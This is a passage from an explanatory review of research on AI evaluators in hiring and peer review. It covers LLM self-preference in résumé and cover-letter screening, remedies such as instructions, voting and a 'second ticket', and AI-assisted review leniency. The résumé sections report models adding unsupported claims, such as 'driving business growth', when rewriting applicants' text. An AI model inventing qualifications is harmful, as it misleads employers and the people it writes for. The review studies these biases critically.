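The smallest models showed little or no preference. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to features of style that resemble their own. Another possible explanation is that the smallest models can hardly do the task. For Llama 3.2 1B, the regression predicted the choices barely better than chance, even with authorship and all the measured features included. A model that picks almost at random shows no preference for its own writing. Small models may also write worse summaries. Each evaluator in this test judged only its own, so the results can't separate the effect of size on judging from its effect on writing.

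### The check against human judges

For three of the evaluators, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers also asked 18 people recruited online which summary was better. Nine compared human summaries with machine ones, and the other nine compared summaries by two different models. The participants rated each summary for clarity, fluency, coherence, conciseness and overall quality before choosing one.

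All three evaluators picked their own summary every time, including in the pairs where people preferred the human one. In the earlier version, Xu and colleagues reported this as a bias of 100% and acknowledged it came from only 30 pairs per evaluator.

The 100% figure doesn't show how often the evaluator disagreed with people. It is the evaluator's rate of agreement with people when they prefer the machine's summary, minus its rate of agreement when they prefer the human one. An evaluator that always picks its own text has rates of 100% and 0%. If people preferred the human summary in 2 of the 30 pairs, the evaluator disagreed with them 7% of the time. If they preferred it in 20, it disagreed 67% of the time. The gap would be 100 points in both cases, but only the higher rate of disagreement would alarm an employer.

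The perfect record isn't surprising, either. A model that picks its own summary 99% of the time has about a 70% chance of picking it in all 30 pairs. The check shows that these evaluators didn't switch to the human summary when people thought it was better. It can't show how often that happens, and with only three judges for each comparison, even the verdict on a single pair may reflect the judges' taste.

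### When the model only polishes

In the polishing version of the experiment, Xu and colleagues told the models not to add skills, remove information or exaggerate, and to keep the summary about the same length.

The preference persisted, but for some models it shrank a lot. GPT-4o's controlled gap fell from 82 to 49 points and Qwen's from 78 to 47, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell only from 67 to 63. The six larger models still chose their own version in an estimated 73% to 84% of pairs when the measured features were equal. This is the best evidence in the study that evaluators respond to machine wording itself, because the polishing model was not given the rest of the résumé and couldn't add, for example, a degree from the education section.

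The gaps may be smaller because part of the earlier preference came from the facts the models had picked out of the résumé for their new summaries. Light editing may also shrink the gaps because it leaves fewer differences between the two versions. In the printed example, a candidate with more than 20 years in customer service opens with "Dedicated, Driven, and Dynamic". GPT-4o kept all three adjectives and changed little else. DeepSeek-V3 replaced them with "Results-driven professional", and its controlled gap fell by only 8 points, compared with 33 for GPT-4o. A single example can't prove that heavier editing explains the difference, but anyone with the texts could check by measuring how much each model changed.

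The same example shows how hard it is to change only the wording. The candidate claimed a "proven ability to establish rapport with clients". DeepSeek-V3 changed this to a "proven track record" of building strong client relationships, which is a slightly bigger claim. Llama 3.2 1B added that the candidate had experience "driving business growth", which the original didn't mention.

Models invent much more when applicants ask them to tailor a résumé to a job. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026), three openly available models rewrote real résumés to fit real job postings. Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences contained claims that the original résumé did not support. The rewritten résumés matched the postings better, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when Pappalardo removed or replaced the unsupported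 content.

The screener in that study was a similarity score, not a chatbot, and the prompts encouraged changes that Xu and colleagues had forbidden. Invention was presumably much less common in the polishing test. But the result suggests that some of the preference for rewritten résumés may be for better qualifications that the candidate doesn't have, rather than for style.

### One model's summary against another's

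A general preference for machine text would produce the same gaps, so these results don't show that the applicant's tool has to match the employer's. Xu and colleagues therefore had three models compare their own summaries with each other's. In the table, a positive gap means the evaluator favored its own text over the other model's, and a negative gap means the reverse.

| Evaluator | Rival | Raw gap | Controlled gap | Controlled gap, polished |
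|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 28 | 12 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39 | −18 | −21 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | 45 | 5 | −25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | 2 | −3 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | −7 | 2 | 6 |

DeepSeek-V3 favored its own text in every comparison. GPT-4o, which had the strongest preference for its own text over human writing, chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own about 70% of the time. Llama showed little preference when the models wrote from scratch, but strongly favored its own polished summaries over GPT-4o's.

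GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both judged DeepSeek-V3's summaries better than GPT-4o's. Self-preference would have led each model to favor its own summaries. The simplest explanation is that both models prefer the kind of summary DeepSeek-V3 writes.

Averaging all six comparisons gives a rough estimate of self-preference, the advantage a summary gets when the model that wrote it is the judge. If DeepSeek-V3's summaries are simply more attractive, that raises DeepSeek-V3's gap against GPT-4o and lowers GPT-4o's gap against DeepSeek-V3 by about the same amount, so the effect mostly cancels out in the average. The average is 16 points in the raw figures and 2 points in the controlled ones. For the polished summaries, the controlled average is 4 points.

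Against human writers, the same three models had raw gaps of 96 to 98 points and controlled gaps of 72 to 82. So most of the advantage over human text can't come from self-preference. The controlled average of 2 points is also close to the 1.9-point premium that Żatuchin calculated for products, papers and films, using different models and texts.

The estimate is rough because it covers only three models, and one comparison, between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama, contributes a large part of the raw average. The controls may also remove part of the preference itself, so the true figure for these models could be well above 2 points. But even the raw average of 16 points is equivalent to a model choosing its own text only 58% of the time.

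The human judges add little here because the estimate that adjusts for their choices is so imprecise. Llama's adjusted preference for its own text over GPT-4o's was about 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −22 to 47. The current version of the paper corrects an earlier one, which called the result significant and gave the interval as 12.4 to 13.4, implausibly narrow for 30 pairs.

For an applicant, the most useful test would compare a rival model's summary with a human one. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and its own to nearly every human summary. It would be odd if it didn't also prefer DeepSeek-V3's to the human ones. An applicant facing GPT-4o as a screener would then have gained at least as much from DeepSeek-V3 as from GPT-4o itself, which is the opposite of what the matching theory predicts. (An audit of cover letters looks more directly at which tool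 the applicant used.)

### The hiring simulation

Employers choose among many candidates, so the researchers also simulated shortlists. For each run, they drew five candidates from one occupation. Each candidate entered the pool twice, once with the human summary and once with a summary written by the evaluator. The evaluator saw the ten summaries in random order and had to pick exactly four for interview. An evaluator with no preference would pick two human and two machine summaries on average. The researchers ran this 30 times for each of 24 occupations with each of three evaluators, for a total of 2,160 shortlists.

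According to Xu and colleagues, candidates who used the evaluator's model were "23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted" than equally qualified candidates with human-written summaries. The low figure is for automobile jobs and the high one is for sales. But the axis on the appendix charts is labeled "AI% − Human%", which is a difference in percentage points, not a relative likelihood.

The figure is probably the selection gap again, applied to places on the shortlist. If so, a gap of 60 points in sales means that machine summaries took 80% of the places and human ones 20%, or 3.2 places against 0.8. The pool contained five of each, so a machine summary was four times as likely to get an interview. In automobile jobs, a gap of 23 points means 61.5% against 38.5%, which made a machine summary 1.6 times as likely to get one.

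"AI%" could also mean the share of the five machine summaries that made the shortlist. A gap of 60 points would then mean that 70% of machine summaries and 10% of human ones made it, a ratio of seven to one. The ratio for automobile jobs would be about 1.8 to one. On either reading, "60% more likely" greatly understates the result for sales. If machine summaries had been 60% more likely to make the shortlist, they would have taken about 2.5 of the four places.

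The simulated gaps are much smaller than those in the paired test, where these three evaluators had raw gaps of 96 to 98 points. This is probably because the simulated pool contained different people. Two summaries of the same candidate differ in little except the writing, but in a mixed pool a human-written summary can be chosen because its candidate is better qualified, for example because they have managed a sales team while another has just left school. Real applicants also differ, so the simulated gaps are probably a better guide to hiring than the paired ones.

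The simulation still differs from real hiring in ways that could widen or narrow the gap. Every candidate's résumé competes against another version of itself. An evaluator that noticed this might reasonably choose only one version to avoid interviewing the same person twice, and its preference is strongest when it chooses between the two. The prompt asked for the best fit "for the role" without saying what the role was. The researchers also treated the two versions as equal in content, although a machine summary could mention a qualification that the candidate's own summary left out.

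The more serious limitation for the matching theory is that the evaluator wrote every machine summary in the pool. A preference for machine text in general would have produced the same shortlists. The simulation shows that human summaries lose to the evaluator's own, but it didn't test whether another model's summaries would lose too.

Nobody has tested why the gap differs by occupation. A press release from the school where Xu is a doctoral student, *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026), suggested that standardized language and formatting in sales and accounting may make machine résumés resemble what the evaluator selects for. Language is a plausible explanation, but formatting can't explain much because the evaluators saw only short summaries.

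Xu and colleagues also warn of a "lock-in" effect that could occur if the advantage lasted over many rounds of hiring. If one model's style kept helping applicants get interviews, more of them would adopt it, and their résumés would sound increasingly alike. The simulation covers only single rounds, with a fixed, equal mix of human and machine summaries.

### How the figures changed in the retelling

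The business school says *The Register*, *El Confidencial*, the *New York Post* and *Business Insider* covered the study. The school's release called the controlled gaps "self-preference rates" of 67% to 82%. TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, a news page from an AI institute at the same university, presented these gaps as frequencies, reporting that models selected their own résumés over human ones "roughly 67% to 82% of the time".

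That confuses the gap with the share of choices, which would be about 83% to 91%. Those shares are estimates for pairs that are equal on the measured features. The six larger models chose their own summary in 96% to 99% of the pairs they actually saw. Both pages also repeated the claim that applicants were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, so readers saw smaller effects than the researchers had found.

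The paper's wording makes these mistakes easy to make. Xu and colleagues describe the largest raw gap as "98% more likely", which literally means about twice as likely, but GPT-4o was about 80 times as likely to choose its own summary as the human one.

Other coverage overstated the role of matching. Evil HR Lady's *AI Resume Screeners Have a Favorite Candidate* (2026), a commentary for people who work in hiring, says that the preference for AI-written résumés increases when the same model writes and screens them. That was true of DeepSeek-V3, but GPT-4o's preference was no stronger for its own résumés than for DeepSeek-V3's. A company that relied on this claim might switch to a screening model that few applicants use, which would probably leave people who write their own résumés no better off.

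### An instruction and a vote

Xu and colleagues tested two ways of reducing the bias. Both are based on the idea that a model favors its own text because it can in some sense recognize it. Other research examines this possibility directly.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they instructed the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written each résumé and to judge only the quality of the content. In the second, the evaluator and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, chose a summary by majority vote. The table shows the controlled gap against human text, in points.

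| Evaluator | No remedy | Instruction | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction is free to add and worked well for Llama, but it left most of the gap in place for the other two models. GPT-4o still chose its own summary about 80% of the time. The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. Xu and colleagues first reported that the instruction cut GPT-4o's gap by 40 points, from 88 to 48, but the current version reports a cut of 21 points. An employer would have to test the instruction on its own screening model before relying on it.

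The drop for Llama doesn't show that self-recognition caused the bias. The instruction mentions human and AI authorship but not the evaluator's own writing, so a model with a general preference for machine text could respond to it in the same way. Llama may also have responded to the request to focus on content, which would make sense if it had been rewarding polish.

The vote looks more impressive, but most of its effect is simple arithmetic. With three voters, the large model decides the outcome only when the two small ones disagree. Suppose that both small models flip coins. They disagree half the time, and the large model then decides. The other half of the time they agree, and the result is pure chance, with a gap of zero. For GPT-4o the overall gap would be

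½ × 82 + ½ × 0 = 41.

Two models voting at random would halve any gap, whatever caused it. Llama 3.2 1B chose almost at random in the main test, and the 3B model wasn't much more consistent. The observed gap of 30 points is even smaller than halving would produce, possibly because the two small models agreed more than half the time. They belong to the same family and may share a habit, such as picking the first option, that would often make them outvote GPT-4o together without favoring either kind of text. They may also have leaned slightly toward the human summaries.

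Random votes dilute good judgment as much as bias. Suppose that a large model picks the stronger of two candidates 90% of the time. With two coin-flipping voters, it decides half the cases and chance decides the rest, so the panel is right

½ × 90% + ½ × 50% = 70%

of the time. The gap has halved, and the employer's error rate has tripled from 10% to 30%. Better voters would avoid this, but models capable of judging candidates well were also the ones with large gaps against human writers.

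Xu and colleagues measured how the remedies changed the gap, but not whether the evaluators still chose good candidates. Choosing at random would also reduce the gap to zero, while ignoring the candidates' merits. A proper test of a remedy would use pairs of different candidates where the employer already knows who is stronger, for instance from their later job performance.

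## The view that what matters is which AI tool the applicant used

Once every applicant uses AI, a preference for machine-written text no longer gives any of them an advantage, but the choice of tool still might. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) found that the same candidate's score depended on which model wrote the cover letter. They call this *technological stratification*, meaning that applicants fare differently because of the tools they and the employer use. They expect it to hurt poorer applicants most, because they assume that the better tools cost money.

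The résumé study compared the writing of three models with one another. Pagan and colleagues compared eleven.

### The letters and the scores

Pagan and colleagues took real CVs and job advertisements from public datasets and picked ten jobs, from primary school teacher to chief financial officer. For each job, they used a sentence encoder, a small model that measures how similar two texts are, to rank the CVs by similarity to the advertisement. The 25 closest CVs became the strong candidates, and 25 from further down the ranking became the weaker ones. They left out the worst matches because evaluators rejected those too easily.

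Eleven models each wrote one letter per candidate, for 11 × 50 × 10 = 5,500 letters. Nine are hosted models, which run on a company's servers. These are GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google, and V3.2 and V4 Flash from DeepSeek. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, are small enough to run on a laptop. Each model was prompted to write 350 to 400 words and leave out anything it was unsure of. Every letter ended with the gender-neutral name "Alexis".

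The nine hosted models also acted as evaluators, scoring one application at a time from 1 to 10, so position bias could not affect the results. Each evaluator scored the CV alone, the letter alone, and the two together, four times each. The CVs alone required 500 × 9 × 4 = 18,000 scores, and each of the other two conditions required 5,500 × 9 × 4 = 198,000, for a total of 414,000.

The table shows the average scores.

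| What the evaluator received | Strong candidates | Weaker candidates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV alone | 4.20 | 1.95 | 2.25 |
| Letter alone | 6.05 | 4.16 | 1.89 |
| CV and letter | 4.83 | 2.71 | 2.12 |

The letters made everyone look better. A weaker candidate's letter scored about as well as a strong candidate's CV. But the evaluators could still tell the stronger candidates from the weaker ones, and they agreed closely on which were better.

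These scores are low. The evaluators' instructions defined 4 to 6 as a relevant background without enough specific experience, and 7 or 8 as a strong match. By that standard, the average "strong" candidate was not qualified. The candidates also hadn't applied for the job. Real applicants choose jobs they think they can do, so their CVs would probably have given the writer models more relevant material to use.

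### Which letters scored best

For each writer model, the researchers measured how far its letters scored above or below the evaluator's average. When evaluators received only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the largest average advantage, at 0.45 points, followed by GPT-4o mini at 0.44 and Gemini 3 Flash at 0.36. Llama came last, at −0.53, and all nine evaluators scored letters from both locally run models below average. The gap between Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama was about one point, or half the gap between strong and weaker candidates in the same condition.

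Most of this disappeared when the evaluators could also read the CV. The largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points, shared by GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-4o mini, which had been nearly tied for first, dropped to −0.05. The two local models stayed at the bottom. The evaluators also agreed much less about which model wrote best. The average correlation between their rankings of the writers fell from 0.63 to 0.27, where 1 means identical rankings.

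Employers who ask for a cover letter nearly always ask for a CV too, so the smaller figures are the better guide to hiring. An advantage of 0.12 points is about one-eighteenth of the difference between strong and weaker candidates.

Pagan and colleagues also compared the letters head to head, counting a tie as half a win and leaving out evaluators that had written either letter. With the CV visible, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each won 56% of their comparisons, and those by DeepSeek V3.2 won 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5's letters did worst among the hosted models, winning 47%. DeepSeek-R1-8B's won 42% and Llama's 36%. An applicant choosing among hosted models would therefore gain or lose little, while one using Llama would be at a clearer disadvantage. Even so, Llama's selection gap was only −28 points, whereas human summaries in the résumé study lost to those of the larger models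 by more than 90 points before any adjustment. The evaluators in that study, however, saw no other part of the résumé.

Self-preference was also small. With the CV visible, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average, GPT-5 mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. Pagan and colleagues describe these figures as self-preference, but other evaluators also scored the same letters above average. Letters by DeepSeek V4 Flash had an average advantage of 0.10 points across all nine evaluators, so the other eight must have averaged about 0.09. Subtracting that from 0.22 leaves roughly 0.13 points for self-preference. The same calculation leaves about 0.08 points for GPT-5 mini and 0.02 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

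### Which evaluators were most neutral

An employer can't control which tools applicants use, but it can choose the evaluator. To find the most neutral one, Pagan and colleagues had each evaluator's scores rank the eleven letters for every candidate. The middle rank is 6, so a writer's rank gap is

*g* = 6 − rank.

A letter in second place has a gap of 4. The researchers averaged each writer's gaps over all candidates, dropped the minus signs and added up the eleven results. An evaluator with no consistent preference would score near zero, and one that ranked the writers in the same order every time would score 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 30.

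With the letter alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most neutral evaluator, at 9.6, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was the least neutral, at 11.2. These scores are so close that the order means little. With the CV added, Gemini 3.5 Flash became the most neutral, at 6.3, and DeepSeek V3.2 became the least neutral, as its score rose from 10.7 to 14.9.

Ranks don't reflect the size of a difference, so a letter that scores a quarter of a point higher moves up as far as one that scores two points higher. The researchers therefore also calculated how much of the explainable variation in each evaluator's scores came from the writer's identity. With the letter alone, this measure put the evaluators in a different order. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3.2 were the most sensitive to the writer, at 18.8% and 17.9%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was among the least, at 7.5%. With the CV included, the two measures agreed. The writer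 accounted for 4% of the explainable variation for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

There is thus a fairly good case for using Gemini 3.5 Flash when an employer screens CVs and letters together. But that case is based only on neutrality between AI tools. An evaluator could treat letters from all eleven models alike and still mark down letters written by people.

Pagan and colleagues also advise employers to keep the model that helps applicants write separate from the model that screens them, and give DeepSeek V3.2 as their example of the risk. It is an odd example because DeepSeek V3.2 most strongly favored text from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which it ranked about two places above the middle, so separating the two roles would have left most of its bias in place.

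### How a letter can cost a stronger candidate a place

Small differences in score matter most near the cutoff for a shortlist. To measure how often they displaced stronger candidates, Pagan and colleagues simulated shortlists of 25 from each pool of 50. The evaluator first ranked the candidates by its scores for their CVs, and the top 25 counted as strong. The researchers then gave every strong candidate a letter by one writer model and every weaker candidate a letter by another, and ranked the pool again by the scores for CV and letter together. They counted the strong candidates who fell out of the top 25, with ties going to the strong candidate.

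Even when the same model wrote everyone's letter, an average of 8.2% of strong candidates lost their places, with a range of 7.6% to 9.5% depending on the model. Pagan and colleagues attribute this to noise in the scoring. An evaluator may give the same CV a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next, which can make candidates near the cutoff swap places. But some letters make a better case than others by the same model, so part of the 8.2% may reflect the content of the letters rather than noise.

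In the worst pairing, the strong candidates had letters by Llama and the weaker ones had letters by DeepSeek V3.2. The share of strong candidates who lost their places rose by 7.3 percentage points over the same-writer rate, and

0.073 × 25 ≈ 1.8.

In total, about four of the 25 strong candidates lost their places, and about two of those losses came from the difference between the writer models. The effect varied with the evaluator. When GPT-4o mini scored the candidates, the increase reached 12.8 points, or about three candidates.

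This worst case happens only if every strong candidate uses the weakest tool and every weaker candidate uses one of the best. Suppose instead that half of each group used Llama and half used DeepSeek V3.2. In a quarter of the match-ups between a strong and a weaker candidate, the strong one would have used Llama and the weaker one DeepSeek, but in another quarter it would be the reverse, which protects the stronger candidate. The shortlist would probably be about as good as before, though Llama users would still lose places to DeepSeek users.

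The candidates who swap places are also likely to be close in quality, because a fraction of a point can't move someone from the top of the list to the bottom. But that hardly helps the person who misses out. Pagan and colleagues note that an interviewer can catch a weak candidate who got through, whereas a strong candidate whom the screener rejects never gets an interview and can't know that the letter was the reason.

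The simulation let half the pool through. Many employers interview a much smaller share, so the effect on a shortlist of five could be larger or smaller.

### What the evaluators rewarded

Pagan and colleagues then tried to explain the scores by features of the writing. They measured twenty of them in each letter, including its length, vocabulary, readability, emotional tone and closeness to the job advertisement and to the CV. For each evaluator they fitted a ridge regression, which predicts the score as a weighted sum of the features. It chooses the weights β that make

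Σ (actual score − predicted score)² + λ Σ β²

as small as possible. The second term penalizes large weights, which keeps the estimates stable when features overlap, as word count and sentence count do. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For the scores based on the letter alone, the researchers left out closeness to the CV, because the evaluators had not received the CV. Of the other nineteen features, closeness to the advertisement had by far the largest weight, at 0.83 on average. Readability came next at 0.30. All nine evaluators rewarded longer letters and longer words, and marked letters down for having many paragraphs. Each weight gives the change in score when a feature rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much letters typically differ. GPT-4o mini's letters were 0.59 standard deviations closer to the advertisement than average, which predicts an advantage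 of

0.59 × 0.83 ≈ 0.49 points.

Its actual advantage was 0.44, so this one feature could account for nearly all of it.

It might also explain why GPT-4o mini lost its advantage when the CV was visible. In that condition, the evaluators rewarded closeness to the CV and to the advertisement equally, with a weight of 0.60 for each. Of all the writers, GPT-4o mini leaned furthest toward repeating the advertisement rather than the CV. An evaluator that can check a letter against the candidate's record has good reason to give less credit to one that mostly repeats the advertisement.

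The weights are hard to interpret because none of the features measures the candidate's quality. Pagan and colleagues chose the strong candidates for the similarity of their CVs to the advertisement, so letters based on those CVs are also closer to it. An evaluator that only recognized better candidates would therefore appear to reward closeness to the advertisement. Readability has the same problem, since almost every writer model produced more readable letters for the strong candidates. It also explains the ranking of writers poorly, because Llama wrote the most readable letters and came last. A regression that compared only letters for the same candidate would separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the candidate.

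The researchers also checked for a hidden "fingerprint", a trace of the writer model that affects evaluators' scores but that the measured features don't capture. They first calculated how much of the variation in scores the job, the candidate and the evaluator could explain. They then added either the writer's identity or the features of the text.

| Explanation | Letter alone | CV and letter |
|---|---|---|
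| Job, candidate and evaluator | 66.9% | 90.6% |
| The same, plus the writer's identity | 69.5% | 91.1% |
| The same, plus the text features | 70.6% | 91.0% |

The features explained about as much as the writer's identity did, and Pagan and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of a fingerprint. This is plausible but not established, because they never included the features and the writer's identity in the same analysis. Features also vary among letters by the same model, so they can explain differences unrelated to which model wrote the letter. If adding the writer's identity after the features left the total at about 91.0%, the features would account for the whole effect, whereas a noticeable rise would mean that something else about the writer matters too.

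The table shows that once the evaluator has the CV, the writer's identity raises the explained share by only about half a percentage point.

Other differences in presentation can change a decision. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates in 17 occupations and produced five versions of each résumé, all meant to contain the same facts. One version had AI-polished prose, one had padding, one used paragraphs instead of bullet points, and one imitated the damage software can cause when extracting text from a file. An automatic check removed five of the 510 résumés because the facts had changed. Six small open models then scored each remaining résumé separately.

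When both candidates' texts were altered in the same way, between 28.5% and 45.6% of the decisions changed, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B was the best at identifying the stronger candidate, at 78%, but it still changed 29.6% of its decisions. In a breakdown for Qwen 2.5 7B, which Chen and Xiao offer only as an illustration, damaged text changed more decisions (47%) than AI polish did (40%).

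These rates probably overstate how often presentation reverses a clear judgment. A tie that becomes a narrow preference counts as a change, and there is no baseline for how often results change when the same résumés are scored twice, like the one Pagan and colleagues subtracted. The evaluators were also much smaller than the hosted models. Still, checking that the file converts cleanly to plain text might help an applicant as much as choosing the right chatbot.

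### Who would be left with the weaker tool

The argument that this bias falls on poorer applicants depends on who uses which model. Some hosted models are free, although Pagan and colleagues assume that people who can't pay for one have only free, locally run models. Anyone can use GPT-5.6 Luna for everyday text messages without a fixed limit, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. Everyone can also use Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the two best writers in the study with the CV visible, in the Gemini app, according to Google's *Gemini 3.5* announcement. Free use of Gemini has a limit that refreshes every five hours, up to a weekly maximum, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, but a cover letter needs very little computing.

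Someone with no money to spare is much more likely to use a free chatbot than to install Llama on a laptop. People who run a local model may do so for privacy or out of technical interest.

A gap between free and paid chatbots is still possible. As of August 2026, free ChatGPT accounts had only the smallest GPT-5.6 model, and the larger ones required payment, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). But the writers' ranking gives little reason to think that paying more gets an applicant a higher-scoring letter. The top three writers in both conditions were all "mini" or "flash" models, the cheaper versions that companies sell alongside their flagships. GPT-4o mini ranked above its successor, GPT-5 mini, when evaluators saw only the letter.

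The two local models did worse in every condition. Both have about eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of running locally. Where a model runs shouldn't matter to an evaluator that receives only the finished text. It's more likely that small models write weaker letters. DeepSeek-R1-8B averaged 288 words when the prompt asked for at least 350, and Llama repeated itself more than any other writer. If those letters were worse, part of their lower score was deserved, but the study can't show how much without human judges.

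### Applicants who write without AI

Pagan and colleagues say that their displacement figures are almost certainly lower bounds, because people who use no AI would face a larger gap. They could not test this directly, since models wrote all 5,500 letters. They infer it from earlier studies of human and machine text, including the one on résumé summaries. A larger gap is plausible, but its size is unknown, because those studies used other models and other kinds of text. Adding a CV might also shrink the disadvantage of human letters as much as it shrank the differences between the writer models.

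An earlier experiment did include applicants without AI. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) scored 520 technology-sector résumés, half from designers and half from project managers, against one design job and one project management job. A random half of the applicants could use GPT-4o to improve their résumés, while the others had a weaker model or none. Each applicant submitted whichever version scored higher, and the employer set a strict cutoff to keep out unqualified people.

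The table shows how many percentage points higher the pass rate was for qualified applicants with GPT-4o than for those in the other half. The last two columns show the gap after a remedy the researchers call a second ticket.

| Tool of the other half | Project manager | Designer | Project manager, second ticket | Designer, second ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 27 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9 | 15 | 8 | 8 |
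| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

Having a reasonably good model mattered much more than having the best one. About 22% of all qualified applicants for the designer job passed. When half of them had GPT-4o and the other half had no AI, the gap was 27 points, which means roughly 36% of those with GPT-4o passed and 9% of those without AI. The gap nearly vanished when the other half had GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI offered for free at the time.

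The scorer in this experiment was a program that compares the words in a résumé with those in the job advertisement, so it did not favor machine prose as such, the way a language model might. GPT-4o presumably helped by reorganizing and rewording résumés to match the advertisement better, so people who write without AI can be at a disadvantage even when no language model judges them. Human recruiters may be harder to sway. In the field experiments in *Labor market signals*, AI improved applicants' cover letters but did not bring them more interview invitations, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

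With the second ticket, the employer runs every résumé through its own model and keeps the better-scoring version. Suppose that an applicant's original résumé would fail. Let *a* be the chance that the applicant's own AI version passes and *h* the chance that the employer's version does. If the two chances are independent, the applicant gets through with probability

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

If two applicants differ only in their tools, the gap between their chances of passing shrinks from *a*₁ − *a*₂ to (1 − *h*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂). For example, if their own versions pass 60% and 40% of the time and the employer's version passes 50% of the time, their chances rise to 80% and 70%, and the gap falls from 20 points to 10.

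The remedy doesn't require the employer to know who used AI, and in every comparison it raised the share of qualified applicants who passed. Its weakness is that the model rewriting a résumé may invent facts. Cohen and colleagues told the models not to add facts and found no invented ones in the samples they inspected, but they did not check every résumé. Pappalardo's tests showed that models often add unsupported claims when they tailor a résumé to a job. An employer that used a second ticket could interview someone for a skill that its own model had made up.

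## Peer review and the view that apparent favoritism is only leniency

The studies of models screening résumés and cover letters only simulated hiring. Researchers can study real decisions in peer review, because several machine learning conferences publish their papers, reviews and scores. Many authors and reviewers at these conferences use AI, so AI-assisted papers often get AI-assisted reviews.

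Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three of these conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They conclude that AI-assisted reviews are lenient toward all weak papers, and that these reviews seemed especially kind to AI-assisted papers only because more of those papers are weak.

The judges in these data are people who used a language model to some extent. Their use may have ranged from having a chatbot correct their grammar to pasting in whatever the chatbot wrote. The results are therefore weaker evidence about models that make choices on their own, as those in the résumé tests did.

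### Finding the AI-assisted texts

The data don't record who used AI, so the researchers estimated it from word frequencies. Their method treats each text as a mixture of human and machine writing,

(1 − α)*P* + α*Q*,

where *P* describes how often each word occurs in human writing, *Q* describes the same for machine writing, and α is the machine's share. They chose the α that made the observed text most probable, and counted a text as AI-assisted if α was above 15%. By this measure, about 3% of papers and 27% of reviews at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted.

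### From 0.38 points to 0.10

ICLR is the most useful of the three conferences because it publishes its rejected papers too. Its reviewers score papers from 1 to 10, where 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 just above it. The table shows the average scores for 2024 and 2025.

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
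| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to both kinds of paper, but the increase was larger for AI-assisted papers (0.63 points) than for the others (0.25 points). The difference of 0.38 points hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for each paper's research area, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 0.53.

The AI-assisted reviewers scored AI-assisted papers 0.59 points below human ones, while human reviewers scored them 0.97 points below. The AI-assisted reviewers were therefore more lenient toward AI-assisted papers but did not prefer them.

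These averages also compare different papers. If the AI-assisted papers that got AI-assisted reviews were better than the rest, their reviewers would look lenient even if they weren't. The researchers therefore examined 10,945 papers that had received at least one review of each kind, and subtracted each paper's average score from human reviews from its average score from AI-assisted reviews. The difference was 0.34 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.24 for human-written ones. This reduces the extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers to 0.10 points, with a p-value of 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

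They then set aside one human review of each paper at random, used its score as a rough measure of the paper's quality, and compared the remaining reviews. Among papers with a set-aside score of 3 or lower, the scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than those in human reviews. The difference nearly disappeared among papers with higher set-aside scores. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest quality band but only 2.2% of the highest.

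Together, these two facts can look like favoritism. Suppose, for example, that AI-assisted reviews add half a point to every weak paper and nothing to any other. If half of the AI-assisted papers are weak, they gain 0.25 points on average. If a quarter of the human papers are weak, they gain 0.125. The AI-assisted papers then gain 0.125 points more on average, although the reviewers treated every weak paper alike. The real shares were similar, with 52% of AI-assisted papers and 28% of human papers in the lowest band.

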